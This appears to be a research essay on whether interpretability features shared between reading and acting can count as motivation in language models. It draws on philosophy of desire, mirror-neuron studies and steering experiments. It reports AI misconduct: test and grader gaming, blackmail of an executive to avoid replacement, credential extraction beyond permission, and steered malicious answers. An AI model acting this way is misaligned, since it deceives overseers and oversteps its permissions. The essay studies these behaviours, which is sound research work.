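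Language models have an obvious use for representations that both register what is happening in a text and influence what comes next. A feature for flattery, learned from novels and letters, registers that a character is flattering someone and also raises the probability of flattering words. Nobody uses the resulting prediction while the model is reading, but when the model is writing the Assistant's reply, the same effect produces flattery. Producing flattery could still be the feature's function even though the feature is usually active without producing any. Millikan notes that the eyeblink reflex has the function of protecting the eye, even though it may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out.

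However, Millikan's definition requires more than having both effects. Pre-training keeps the flattery feature because it helps predict what authors have already written, so its function at that stage is descriptive. If raters later reward flattering replies, and training strengthens the feature's influence because of the flattery it produces, the feature acquires a directive function as well. The passages that activate it might not change, so on this account a researcher couldn't detect the new function from a list of those passages and would need to know what later training rewarded.

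Some philosophers object that Millikan's theory of function would make every representation a pushmi-pullyu one, meaning one that both describes and directs. If so, we could not use the category to identify which features motivate. Ward (2026) makes the more sympathetic point that philosophers have focused on representations of what the world is like and neglected others that neuroscientists study, such as motor commands and error signals. A feature's usual label has the same bias because it describes what the text is about.

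### What it takes to desire something

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes theories of desire that would set different requirements for a motivating feature. On the simplest theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. You can want a mango while sitting at home, as long as you would get one if it were more convenient. But this theory implies that someone who tends to stutter desires to stutter. On a better version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions you believe are likely to bring it about.

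A model that has learned to add decimal places, and does so whatever it believes about the consequences, has a habit rather than an aim, and meets only the simpler of the two definitions. To desire high scores from a reward model, it would have to switch to another behaviour if it learned that decimals lower the score.

Even the better version has counterexamples. A nervous tennis player who believes that a certain kind of serve will cause a double fault may become more likely to serve that way, without wanting to double-fault. Millikan and others avoid this problem by requiring that the state have the function of producing the action. Other philosophers think that judging something good can also move people to act, and that such a judgement is not a desire.

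Some theories say that to desire something is for it to appear good. The counterpart in a model would be an evaluative representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues argue in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) that a "preference vector" they found is one. But a model can also represent that an action has a certain value to someone without being moved to take it, as may be true of Feature 30277 in the Llama model. In *Directive Content* (2020; abstract on PhilPeople), the philosopher Patrick Butlin addresses the general question of what makes a representation an instruction to do something rather than a description of the action as having a certain value.

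Timothy Schroeder argues that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is a common cause of the actions, pleasures and patterns of attention that we associate with desire, and that its output is a kind of unconscious learning. On his theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive this reward-based learning. If I want sunny days, then representing that it is sunny reinforces whatever I was doing beforehand. The representation can be the same one I use to notice the weather, and its connection to learning makes it part of a desire.

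The theory therefore gives the clearest support to the idea that a shared representation can belong to a desire. It also implies that a creature could desire sunny days without being moved to do anything about them or feeling any better when the sun came out, which many philosophers find hard to accept. When a language model is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, a separate program scores its output, so the model's own representations don't determine what training strengthens. That learning stops once developers fix the weights. Taken strictly, Schroeder's theory implies that a deployed model with fixed weights desires nothing, even if it reliably pursues a goal.

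Chatbots seem to express desires, many AI systems arguably pursue goals, and reinforcement learning resembles the learning associated with desire in humans and animals. *Desire in AI*, a chapter for a forthcoming handbook by Butlin, who has defended a rival theory that separates desires from basic drives such as hunger, weighs arguments for and against attributing desires to various systems. It then uses these cases to assess the proposed conditions for desire. Testing the conditions against cases seems right for language models, because they separate things that usually go together in animals. A model can talk about wanting something without pursuing it, or pursue it without having learned anything since its release.

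The action-based theories are the most useful for an audit because developers worry about what a model will do. Auditors can also apply them without knowing whether the model has feelings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that, on most theories of belief and desire, these states have no necessary link to conscious experience.

### The argument against shared features

Imagine that a feature is active both when a model reads about gaming a grader and when it games one. Someone who thinks that the feature is not a desire could argue as follows:

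1. A desire disposes its bearer to act so as to bring about what the desire is for.
2. The feature is active when the model reads about gaming a grader, and the model is not then disposed to game one.
3. Therefore, the feature's being active is not the desire to game a grader.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because if the two were the same thing, one could not occur without the other. Schroeder would reject the first premise, but defenders of action-based theories accept it.

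Observing that the model does not act while it is reading is not enough to establish the second premise, because a model cannot act during the user's turn and can have a disposition without an opportunity to act on it. To test the premise, one could have the model read an article about gaming graders, then give it a coding task with a grader it could exploit, and compare it with a copy that had read about something else. If the two behaved alike, the premise would hold for that article. I expect this for most capable models and most articles, but it would be wrong to assume it for a model trained on thousands of such documents.

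Even if both premises are true, the argument shows only that the feature's activity is not the whole desire. It could still be part of the desire, since a part can be present when the whole is absent. Someone who doesn't want tea still has the concept of tea, and if they later want some, that concept is part of what makes it a desire for tea rather than coffee. The argument would exclude shared features from motivation altogether only if every part of a desire were absent whenever the desire is, and the tea example counts against that.

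### Where the motivation might lie

One could accept the argument and conclude that motivation needs a state that occurs only when the model pursues the objective. The best reason is that identical activity gives identical next-token probabilities. If a model games a grader in one context but not in another, its activity must differ between the two, and a feature that fires in both can't explain the difference by itself. Smith draws a parallel with depression, which can remove people's motivation to do what they still believe is worth doing. Bromwich replies that studies of clinical depression also find impaired thinking, so the parallel is less exact than Smith suggests.

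A state can be active only during an act without being what the model wants. Some such states, like motor commands, only carry out a decision already made. An auditor who waited for one would miss a model that wants to game its graders but has not yet had a chance. Other states are too general to be a desire for anything in particular. For example, a state that marks the start of the Assistant's turn is present in every reply and absent from every article, but it is present whether the model is gaming its graders or writing a poem.

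Alternatively, the shared feature could supply the content of a desire, while the desire's force comes from how the rest of the model uses the feature. This fits both the picture of boxes and Schroeder's theory, in which a representation belongs to a desire because of what it is connected to. It also helps explain why training on descriptions changed conduct in the experiments. If the model uses the same feature to understand a behaviour and to produce it, training on documents about the behaviour can change a part of the model that later helps it act.

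But the use has to be selective. When an Assistant summarises an article about gaming graders, it is producing output and its feature for gaming graders is active, but it is not gaming anything. So whatever makes the feature motivating must distinguish carrying out the behaviour from writing about it. The more fully it does so, the more it resembles the act-specific state that this position was supposed to make unnecessary. The shared feature would then only specify which behaviour the model carries out. That would still be part of motivation, but an auditor who saw only the feature would know what the aim could be, not whether the model had it.

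Motivation may also lie in dispositions spread over the weights, in which case no feature is the right place to look for it. Most of what people want at a given moment is not on their minds. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives the example of Nora, who notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen because she has a standing desire to know what tea is available. In a model, the counterpart of a standing desire would be in the weights, even while the model was reading about something unrelated. Interpretationists go further and treat a desire as a state of the whole organism, which has the desire if attributing it makes good sense of the organism's behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that all viable theories of this type, and all viable dispositional theories that don't require consciousness, imply that language agents have beliefs and desires. Language agents are systems that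 combine a language model with other parts, such as a memory. Butlin considers the objection that they may not be agents, since they choose what to do by querying a language model. According to course slides from Sorbonne Université, Butlin accepts that many of them are agents.

The main weakness of explaining motivation by standing dispositions in the weights is that weights affect behaviour only through the activity they help produce. When a disposition leads the model to game a grader, it does so through some pattern of activity at that time, and one can still ask whether the shared feature is part of that pattern. An account that appeals only to dispositions can also explain too little. If "the model wants high scores" just means that it tends to do things that get high scores, the claim cannot explain why the model does them or predict whether it will do something new when the old methods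 stop working.

The second and third positions are compatible. The weights determine how the model uses each feature, so a standing disposition could consist partly in the model's readiness to act on a shared feature in the right circumstances. On this reading, both positions conflict with the view that the shared feature has no effect on behavior and some other state produces it. Deciding between that view and the other two requires intervening on the model.

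### A toy circuit

This circuit is an illustration, not a description of any real network. It contains a shared feature with activity $f$, which is 3 both when the model reads about gaming a grader and when it games one. It also contains a state $g$, which is 0 in reading and 1 in acting. The circuit's output $o$ changes the model's probability of taking the next step in gaming the grader:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(o-3)}}$$

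In the gated version, the output depends on both states, and $g$ acts as a gate that lets the feature through:

$$o=w\,f\,g,\qquad w=2$$

In the other version, $g$ is the real cause and the feature merely accompanies it:

$$o=6\,g$$

Both versions output 0 in reading and 6 in acting, so the probability of gaming the grader is about 5 percent in reading and 95 percent in acting. (The reading figure is the probability the model would assign to gaming the grader if someone let it act.) Someone who only recorded the activity and the behaviour could not tell the versions apart, however many transcripts they collected. The table shows what happens when a researcher intervenes.

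| Intervention | Context | Output if gated | Output if the feature only accompanies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reading | 0 | 0 |
| None | Acting | 6 | 6 |
| Double the feature | Reading | 0 | 0 |
| Switch $g$ on | Reading | 6 | 6 |
| Switch $g$ off | Acting | 0 | 0 |
| Halve the feature | Acting | 3 | 6 |
| Remove the feature | Acting | 0 | 6 |

Only changes to the feature during acting distinguish the two versions. The reason is clear from how fast the output changes with each state. In the gated version,

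$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial f}=w\,g=2g,\qquad \frac{\partial o}{\partial g}=w\,f=6$$

while in the other version the two rates are 0 and 6. Changing $g$ has the same effect in both, so finding an act-specific state that turns the behaviour on and off does not show that the shared feature is idle. And when $g$ is 0, changing the feature has no effect in either version. If researchers steer a feature while the model is reading and nothing happens, they have not shown that the feature lacks a motivational role.

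Halving the feature shows whether its effect is graded. The probability falls from 95 to 50 percent in the gated version and stays at 95 in the other. Researchers should also compare how much removing the feature lowers the output in reading and in acting. If the drop is the same, the feature probably just makes its topic more likely in whatever the model writes, which neither version of the circuit describes.

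The two versions also differ when the model is doing something unrelated, such as writing honest code, so that $f$ is 0. If $g$ is 1 whenever the Assistant carries out a task, the gated version correctly outputs 0, but the accompanying version outputs 6 and the model games the grader anyway. The accompanying version can describe a model that also does other things only if $g$ is specific to gaming graders. Researchers who find an act-specific state should therefore check whether it is active during other acts. If it is, something else must determine which act the model performs, and the shared feature is an obvious candidate.

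Real features are harder to test because their directions overlap slightly. Suppose that adding 1 to the feature also adds 0.1 to $g$. In the accompanying version, raising the feature by 10 during reading raises $g$ from 0 to 1 and produces an output of 6. This makes the feature seem to drive the behaviour, although the steering worked only by changing $g$, the real cause. Removing the feature during acting affects $g$ less, because it changes the feature by only 3. $g$ falls to 0.7 and the output to 4.2, and the model still has a 77 percent probability of gaming the grader. In the gated version, the output still drops to 0. Removing a feature at its natural level is therefore better evidence than pushing it far beyond that level.

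Removing a feature can also mislead in the opposite direction, making the feature look irrelevant because the model has a backup. Suppose the gated circuit uses the larger of $f$ and another feature, and both are at 3. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both brings the output to 0. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weaker evidence against a motivational role than an ablation that changes the output is for a causal role.

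Finally, a feature can pass all of these tests without being part of what the model wants. In *gated* circuits, knowledge matters as much as aims do. If the model games its grader by reading a file, then removing its representation of where the file is would stop the behaviour too. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, makes a similar point about pleasant and unpleasant states, which must motivate an agent to seek or avoid things, not merely have some effect on what it does. The improved action-based theory of desire suggests how to separate an aim from knowledge of one means to it. Give the model two ways to game the grader, reading the file and hard-coding the test answers, and let $e$ be its estimate of how well each would work:

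$$o_{\text{file}}=2\,f\,g\,e_{\text{file}},\qquad o_{\text{answers}}=2\,f\,g\,e_{\text{answers}}$$

With estimates of 1 for the file and 0.25 for the answers, the outputs are 6 and 1.5, and the model reads the file. If we then tell the model that the file is gone and that the tests never change, and the estimates become 0 and 1, the outputs become 0 and 6. The model switches to hard-coding the answers, while $f$ stays at 3. Removing a feature for the file's location would block only reading the file, whereas removing a feature that specifies the aim would also block hard-coding, which the model had not used before.

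## How do brains represent an action without performing it?

Animals can watch an action without copying it, even though some of the same brain cells are active when they watch and when they act. Neuroscientists have studied these cells since the early 1990s and have found several possible explanations for why watching does not lead to movement. Each describes a way for a representation to help produce an action and still be active when no action follows.

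### Mirror neurons in monkeys

Area F5, towards the front of a macaque's brain, contains cells that fire when the monkey grasps, holds or tears something. Some of them also fire when the monkey sees a person do the same. *Action recognition in the premotor cortex* (Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues, 1996) reports recordings from 532 F5 neurons in two monkeys, 92 of which were these "mirror neurons". A typical one fired when an experimenter took a raisin from a tray, and again when the monkey took it. Seeing the food alone had no effect, and seeing a hand mime the action without food had little or none.

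Of the 92 cells, 29 fired for the same specific action whether the monkey watched it or performed it. One of these fired only for digging food out of a hole with the index finger, whoever did it. Another 56 matched more loosely. For example, a cell might fire for a single grip when the monkey acted but for several grips when it watched. The remaining 7 had no clear match.

A monkey usually sees its own hand when it grasps, so a purely visual cell could look like a mirror neuron. Gallese and colleagues therefore had the monkeys grasp in the dark, and all 14 cells they tested this way still fired. They also considered whether the cells fired during observation because the monkey was preparing to grasp the food. But the cells stopped firing when the experimenter moved the food within the monkey's reach, when preparation should have been strongest, and fired again only when the monkey grasped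 it.

The monkeys' hand and mouth muscles were silent while they watched. So were all 49 neurons that the researchers recorded in the primary motor cortex, which controls the hand more directly than F5 does. This suggested that the monkeys sat still because the shared activity never reached the cells that control the muscles.

### Signals that reach the spinal cord

Later recordings ruled that explanation out. In *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties*, Kraskov, Dancause and colleagues (2009) studied only those F5 cells that send fibres down the pyramidal tract, the main route from the cortex to the spinal cord. They identified these cells by stimulating the tract and finding which cells the pulse reached by travelling backwards along their fibres. They then recorded each cell while an experimenter picked up food between finger and thumb, and while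 the monkey did so.

Of the 64 cells, 14 fired more when the monkey watched and 17 fired less, some of them stopping completely. Fourteen of those 17 fired more than usual when the monkey grasped. In one monkey, the researchers recorded nine arm and hand muscles at the same time as the cells. The proportions hardly changed when they left out sessions with any muscle activity during watching. So some cells send signals towards the spinal cord while the monkey watches without moving.

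Kraskov and colleagues speculate that the suppressed cells help prevent movement by withdrawing excitation that the spinal cord normally receives. To see how this could work, suppose a hand muscle contracts when the combined firing of two groups of cells exceeds 40 spikes per second. The resting rates below are close to the averages the researchers measured, and the other numbers are invented.

| Situation | Facilitated cells | Suppressed cells | Total |
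|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| Watching | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Grasping | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Someone who recorded only the facilitated cells would see no difference between watching and grasping, although those cells supply 20 of the 50 spikes that move the hand. Raising their output from 20 to 45 spikes while the monkey watched would make its hand move, whereas changing the shared feature during reading had no effect in the toy circuit with a gate. Whether artificially boosting a shared representation produces behaviour can therefore depend on whether the rest of the system blocks its effect or only outweighs it.

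Two further findings fit the idea of a threshold. In a 1995 experiment that Gallese and colleagues describe, researchers stimulated people's motor cortex with magnetic pulses. The resulting twitches were larger while people watched someone grasp an object, but only in the muscles they would have used for that movement. Vigneswaran, Philipp and colleagues (2013), in *M1 Corticospinal Mirror Neurons and Their Role in Movement Suppression*, found that the primary motor cortex of monkeys does respond to watching after all. Of 132 output cells, 38 fired more during watching and 27 fired less. The 38 were only half as active as when the monkey itself grasped.

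The threshold is probably only part of the explanation. *Movement initiation and grasp representation*, a later study of macaques, points out that some output cells also fire less during the monkey's own movements, so less firing does not always mean less movement. Nobody in these experiments reactivated the suppressed cells to see whether the monkey would move. F5 also supplies only about 4 percent of the fibres that run from the frontal lobe to the spinal cord, and its direct effects on the finger muscles are weak.

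### Single cells in people

Researchers can rarely record single cells in people. For *Single-Neuron Responses in Humans during Execution and Observation of Actions*, Mukamel, Ekstrom and colleagues (2010) recorded them in 21 epilepsy patients whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The patients watched videos of a hand grasping a mug and looked at pictures of people smiling or frowning. In other trials, they performed the action themselves when they saw a word such as "smile". As a control, they read the same words and did nothing.

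The team recorded 1,177 cells. Of these, 68 responded both when the patient saw an action and when the patient performed the same one, counting only the four regions where such cells were more common than chance would predict. Thirty-three of the 68 fired more in both cases and 21 fired less in both. Another 11 fired more when the patient performed the action and less when the patient watched it, like the suppressed cells in monkeys, and three did the opposite. Mukamel and colleagues suggest that the opposing responses may help prevent unwanted imitation and distinguish one's own actions from other people's.

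In the same four regions, 51 cells responded both to seeing one action and to performing a different one, such as seeing a smile and frowning. Mismatches would outnumber matches by about three to one even if cells responded at random, because four actions allow 12 mismatched pairings and only four matched ones.

Three of the four regions lie in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory. Damage to these regions causes no obvious trouble with movement, and stimulating them electrically does not make people move. Mukamel and colleagues propose that these cells match the sight of an action to a memory of having done it. If so, a cell can fire both when a person watches an action and when the person performs it, even if the cell does not help produce the action.

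In *Hierarchical and context-dependent encoding of actions*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity in two people with paralysed arms and legs as they watched hand actions or tried to perform them. In the motor cortex, 45 percent of the recorded units responded when the participants intended an action, and 11 percent when they watched one. In the superior parietal lobule, a region further back that links vision to action, the figures were 46 and 26 percent. Feedback from a moving hand can't explain these differences, because the participants' hands did not move in either case. A classifier trained on the parietal activity during watching also identified which of three actions the participants intended, with 93 percent accuracy at the best time point.

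One participant then intended one action while watching a video that often showed another. When the participant could ignore the video, parietal activity carried no detectable information about the action it showed. When the participant had to answer a question about the video afterwards, a classifier could identify that action from parietal activity 53 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Motor cortex activity reflected only the intended action in both versions. So a code shared by watching and intending an action isn't necessarily active whenever a person sees that action.

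### Does the activity amount to understanding?

*Premotor cortex and the recognition of motor actions* (1996) proposed that mirror neurons are the basis for understanding what others do. On this account, a monkey knows what its own grasps lead to, so when seeing another's grasp activates the cells that fire during its own, it can recognise what the grasp means.

In *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding*, Hickok replies that a learned association would explain the same firing. Other cells in F5 fire at the sight of a graspable object, and most researchers conclude that the sight calls up a suitable grip, not that the cells understand the object. Hickok argues that mirror neurons should be interpreted the same way until someone shows that they do more.

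Defenders of the theory point to mirror neurons that respond without the usual visual cues. Some fire at the sound of a peanut cracking, and more than half of those tested fire when a hand reaches behind a screen where the monkey knows there is food. Hickok answers that a monkey can also associate a sound with an action and remember the hidden food. A better test would be to disable F5 and see whether the monkey stops recognising actions. Disabling it does impair grasping, but nobody had reported the predicted loss of recognition. Giacomo Rizzolatti and Laila Craighero, who defend the theory, had argued that such tests are not feasible because the mirror system spans several regions in both halves of the brain, and other mechanisms also contribute to recognition. This may explain why the predicted loss had not been reported, but it also makes the theory hard to test.

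*Learning to understand others' actions* gives a different reply, that mirror neurons could arise by association and still contribute to understanding later. This seems right, since how a cell acquired its responses does not settle what the brain now uses them for. But it shows only that mirror neurons could contribute to understanding. In *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"* (2014), Catmur adds that researchers have used "action understanding" to mean anything from perceiving a movement to working out someone's intentions, and that there is little direct evidence that mirror neurons contribute to any of these.

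Both sides in this dispute accept that F5 helps to produce movement, but they disagree about what its cells contribute when the monkey watches an action. For features in language models, the main uncertainty is what they contribute when the model acts.

### Running a decision off-line

Mirror neurons also interested philosophers who defend simulation theory, the view that people predict what others will do by using their own decision-making instead of a separate theory of how minds work (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, *Artificial Empathy*, 2026). Robert Gordon proposed this view in 1986, and Alvin Goldman developed it at length in *Simulating Minds* (2006).

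Suppose you want to predict a colleague's route home, and you know that a bridge on the usual route is closed but your colleague does not. You pretend to want to reach your colleague's house and to believe that the bridge is open, then use your own decision-making to choose a route. You arrive at the route over the bridge, and you treat it as a prediction instead of acting on it. Your decision-making system is running "off-line", which means that it takes pretend beliefs and desires as input and produces no action. On this account, the same machinery makes predictions and decisions, but it is connected differently to everything else in each case.

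Mirror neurons only partly support the idea that people predict others' actions by running their own decision-making off-line. Mirror neurons would let an observer represent a movement they see, whereas off-line decision-making starts with someone's beliefs and desires and predicts what they will do.

Kuhn and colleagues built a small artificial system on the same principle. They trained one agent to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid. They then used its network as the starting point for a second system, which watched another agent head for an edge of the grid while a decoy wandered at random. To predict what it saw, the second system had to estimate how much the agent valued each position. It had learned these estimates only for prediction, but when the researchers let it use them to choose its own moves, it reached the edge almost as well as the agent it had watched. The researchers tested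 only one simple task, and they chose a starting network similar in structure to the agent it had to predict.

### Pretend desires

Philosophers disagree about what a pretend desire is. In *Recreative Minds* (2002), Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft argue that imagination includes desire-like states as well as belief-like ones. People watching *Othello* seem to want Desdemona to live, yet they know she does not exist and do not try to save her. On this view, their desire-like state produces suspense and pity without a real desire's usual effect on action.

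Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, in *Mindreading* (2003), see no need for a desire-like state to explain pretence. On their account, a child who talks into a banana imagines that it is a telephone and has an ordinary desire to behave as someone on the telephone would. Tyler Doggett and Andy Egan defended the desire-like state in 2007 with the case of someone absorbed in a game who imagines robbing a bank and points a finger at the "teller". They think an imagined belief and an imagined desire together produce the gesture, much as a real belief and desire would produce a real robbery.

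Their account fits players who are too absorbed to think about acting a part. But if an imagined desire for money can move someone to point a finger, something must stop it from moving them to take real money. Nichols and Stich can explain this more easily, because they hold that the player only wanted to behave like a robber within the game.

On either account, the player and a real robber can share the concept of robbing a bank, and neither account requires a concept that is active only in real robbers. Currie, Ravenscroft, Doggett and Egan say that the player holds the thought in a different way from the robber, while Nichols and Stich say that the player has an ordinary desire for something else.

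### Where the comparison with a language model breaks down

The evidence from brains shows only that a representation can help produce an action even though it is also active when no action follows. Other cells, a threshold or the demands of the task can determine whether the action occurs. The fact that a feature fires on descriptions therefore doesn't show that it is merely descriptive.

When a monkey watches an action without moving, its output cells are firing and its muscles are free to contract, so its stillness needs an explanation. A language model also makes predictions while it reads a user's message, but they go unused, so nothing inside the model has to prevent it from acting. Its inactivity while reading is therefore no evidence that it contains anything like the monkey's suppressed cells.

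Sharing is also less surprising in a model than in a brain. Seeing someone smile and smiling oneself have little in common physically, so a cell that responds to both needs explaining. For a model, the description and the act are both text and can even be the same text, as when a command that deletes files appears in a manual and in the model's own work. The human experiment found six cells that responded to seeing an action, performing it and reading the word for it. These were the cells most like a feature that fires on descriptions, but Mukamel and colleagues deliberately did not count them as matching cells.

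Kraskov and colleagues could identify output cells by tracing their fibres to the pyramidal tract. A language model has no separate tract for its own actions. The same final layer produces a summary of an article, a villain's lines in a story and a command that deletes real files, so a feature's connection to the output does not show whether the feature helps describe an act or carry it out.

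## Does steering a shared feature show that it motivates?

Research on emergent misalignment provides one of the clearest cases of a context-general feature that affects behavior. Adding this single feature's direction to GPT-4o's activations can make the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it makes malicious versions of the model behave better. The feature also fires when the model only reads about unpleasant people.

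### The toxic persona feature

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained copies of GPT-4o on thousands of conversations in which the assistant writes insecure code or gives wrong advice on one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. They asked each copy 44 unrelated questions, and another model graded the answers for malice from 1 to 5. Answers graded 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

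To look for the cause, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activity from before post-training. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after the bad training, then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. For each of the 40 that produced the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75 times the typical size of the activity at that layer, and kept the highest at which no more than 10 percent of the answers were incoherent. Feature 10, the tenth in the ranking, had the strongest effect. When a user offered to grant the steered model one wish, its answer was a wish for "unlimited control over the lives of all people". Subtracting the feature's direction from the malicious copies reduced their misaligned answers.

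On web text, the feature fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as German servicemen joking about their wartime attacks. In chat logs, it fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and especially on those that tell the model to play a character without scruples. If one prompt of this type and one ordinary prompt are chosen at random, the feature's peak activity is higher on the first 96 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the feature represents a type of character, and call it the "toxic persona" feature.

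They also found a likely reason why the training increased the feature's activation. Adding the feature's direction to the original model, with no other change, made the model better at predicting the bad advice in the training data and worse at predicting nearly all of the good advice. The feature, which the model had learned from reading about nasty people, was therefore already useful for producing bad advice. On Millikan's account, a descriptive feature could acquire a directive function in this way.

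But the feature did not account for everything the malicious copies did. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, and no single feature reproduced any copy's mix of misbehaviour. Six of the ten features that best controlled misalignment relate to sarcasm or satire. One of them fires on joke advice, which the writer usually doesn't want anyone to follow. These features raised the misalignment score even though the grader excluded obviously satirical answers. So a feature for a manner of speaking can make a model sound malicious, and a high score is weak evidence that the steered feature represents a wish to do harm.

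The toxic persona feature may influence the model's aims indirectly. If it represents a type of character, turning it up changes which character the model plays. The new character would have different aims, but those aims could depend on other features.

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) reports similar features that are more active in emergently misaligned versions of Llama and Qwen. Vetter and colleagues steered candidate features in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, increasing their activity in well-behaved models and decreasing it in misaligned ones.

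### Emotions learned from stories

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started from descriptions and looked for effects on conduct. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. One of the stories for "desperate" is about a man whose rent cheque has bounced and who takes his headphones to a pawn shop. The researchers averaged the model's activity over the stories for each emotion $e$, giving $\bar{x}_e$, and subtracted the average over all the emotions:

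$$v_e=\bar{x}_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar{x}_{e'}$$

They then removed the directions in which the model's activity varies most on emotionally neutral dialogues, since these were unlikely to have anything to do with emotion. To steer with the resulting emotion vector at strength $s$, they changed the activity $x$ to

$$x+s\,n\,\frac{v_e}{\|v_e\|}$$

where $n$ is the typical size of the activity at that layer.

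One experiment tested the model's preferences among 64 activities by asking it to choose between two at a time, in all 4,032 ordered pairs. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players based on the results of their games. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583. The "blissful" vector tended to be more active when the model read about higher-rated activities (a correlation of 0.71), and the "hostile" vector when it read about lower-rated ones (−0.74).

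The researchers then added an emotion vector to half of the activities, at strength 0.5, and left the other half alone. "Blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time over an equally rated one would now be chosen about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the vector's original correlation with the ratings.

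The researchers changed the model's activations only at the tokens in the user's question that described an activity, and the model's choice changed afterwards. The attention mechanism in language models lets the computation at one token draw on activations at earlier tokens, so a state that forms while the model is reading can affect what it does later. Steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers, although the correlations were about the same across layers, so the model may take its evaluation of the options from those layers.

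It is less clear how the model interpreted the options. The researchers also asked it to describe some of the activities while they steered the same tokens. With "blissful" at strength 0.3, it called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it wrote about brightening someone's day and did not mention fraud. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that strong steering may degrade the model's perception of the input. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model misreading the activities, and choosing an activity because of a misreading does not show motivation to do it.

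The same vectors also changed how the model behaved in longer tasks. In one task, the model plays Alex, a company's AI assistant, and learns from emails that the company will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for this task because the final version too often recognised that it was being tested. In another task, the model must write code that adds up a list of numbers faster than any honest solution can. It can pass the tests with a formula that works only because the numbers in the test lists are evenly spaced. The table gives the rates of misconduct in both tasks.

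| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Games the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added at 0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| "Calm" subtracted at 0.05 | 66% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted at 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added at 0.05 | 0% | 0% |

On seven impossible coding tasks, the rate of gaming rose from about 5 percent when "desperate" was subtracted at a steering strength of 0.1 to about 70 percent when it was added at the same strength. In the researchers' example of added desperation making a model cheat, the transcript shows no visible emotion.

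These results show that a direction found in stories about bounced cheques can strongly affect whether the Assistant cheats. The "desperate" direction made the model more likely to blackmail and to cheat to pass a test, though it represents neither blackmail nor passing a test. In each task the scenario supplied the aim, and desperation seems to have changed how far the model would go to achieve it. Here a direction that generalizes across contexts seems to supply some of a desire's strength without determining what the desire is for.

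Another possibility is that steering made the situation look worse to the model. When the researchers had the model complete "He feels", steering toward "desperate" produced a man who begs, threatens suicide and has called 58 times. In the blackmail scenario, they steered throughout the task, including while the model read the emails. In one steered transcript, the model describes being replaced as being "permanently destroyed in minutes". A model that has come to believe it faces destruction could resort to blackmail without any change in its aims.

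### When more of a feature means less of the behaviour

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a harder case. A user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the filesystem for credentials, read the source code of the program that managed them, and tried to extract them from that program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired from time to time and peaked when the model suggested reading the memory.

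Adding this feature often made the model refuse, at strengths well below those that make it incoherent, whereas a feature that drove the search should have made the model search more. Subtracting the feature also reduced the search, but the model then carried on by ordinary means and did not consider looking in the program's memory. In some other settings, moderate steering with similar features increased the misconduct, while stronger steering led to refusals.

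Anthropic proposes that such features represent both a forbidden action and something bad about it. On this account, weak steering makes the action more salient, so the model is more likely to take it. Strong steering activates what the researchers call a "guilt/refusal circuit", which overrides the action.

A toy calculation shows how one feature could produce all of these results. Suppose the feature's activity $a$ pushes the model towards the action, but above a level of 4 it also triggers a stronger push towards refusal:

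$$o=2a-6\max(0,\,a-4),\qquad P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(o-3)}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the forbidden action.

| Activity $a$ | Output $o$ | Probability of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 4 | 73% |
| 4 | 8 | 99% |
| 5 | 4 | 73% |
| 6 | 0 | 5% |

If the feature is naturally at 4, as it might have been during the credential search, either raising or lowering it makes the action less likely. If it is naturally at 2, a moderate increase makes the action more likely and a large one makes it less likely. In both cases, the feature at its natural level helps cause the action. A feature can therefore motivate a behaviour even if adding more of it suppresses that behaviour, and the result of lowering it is more informative.

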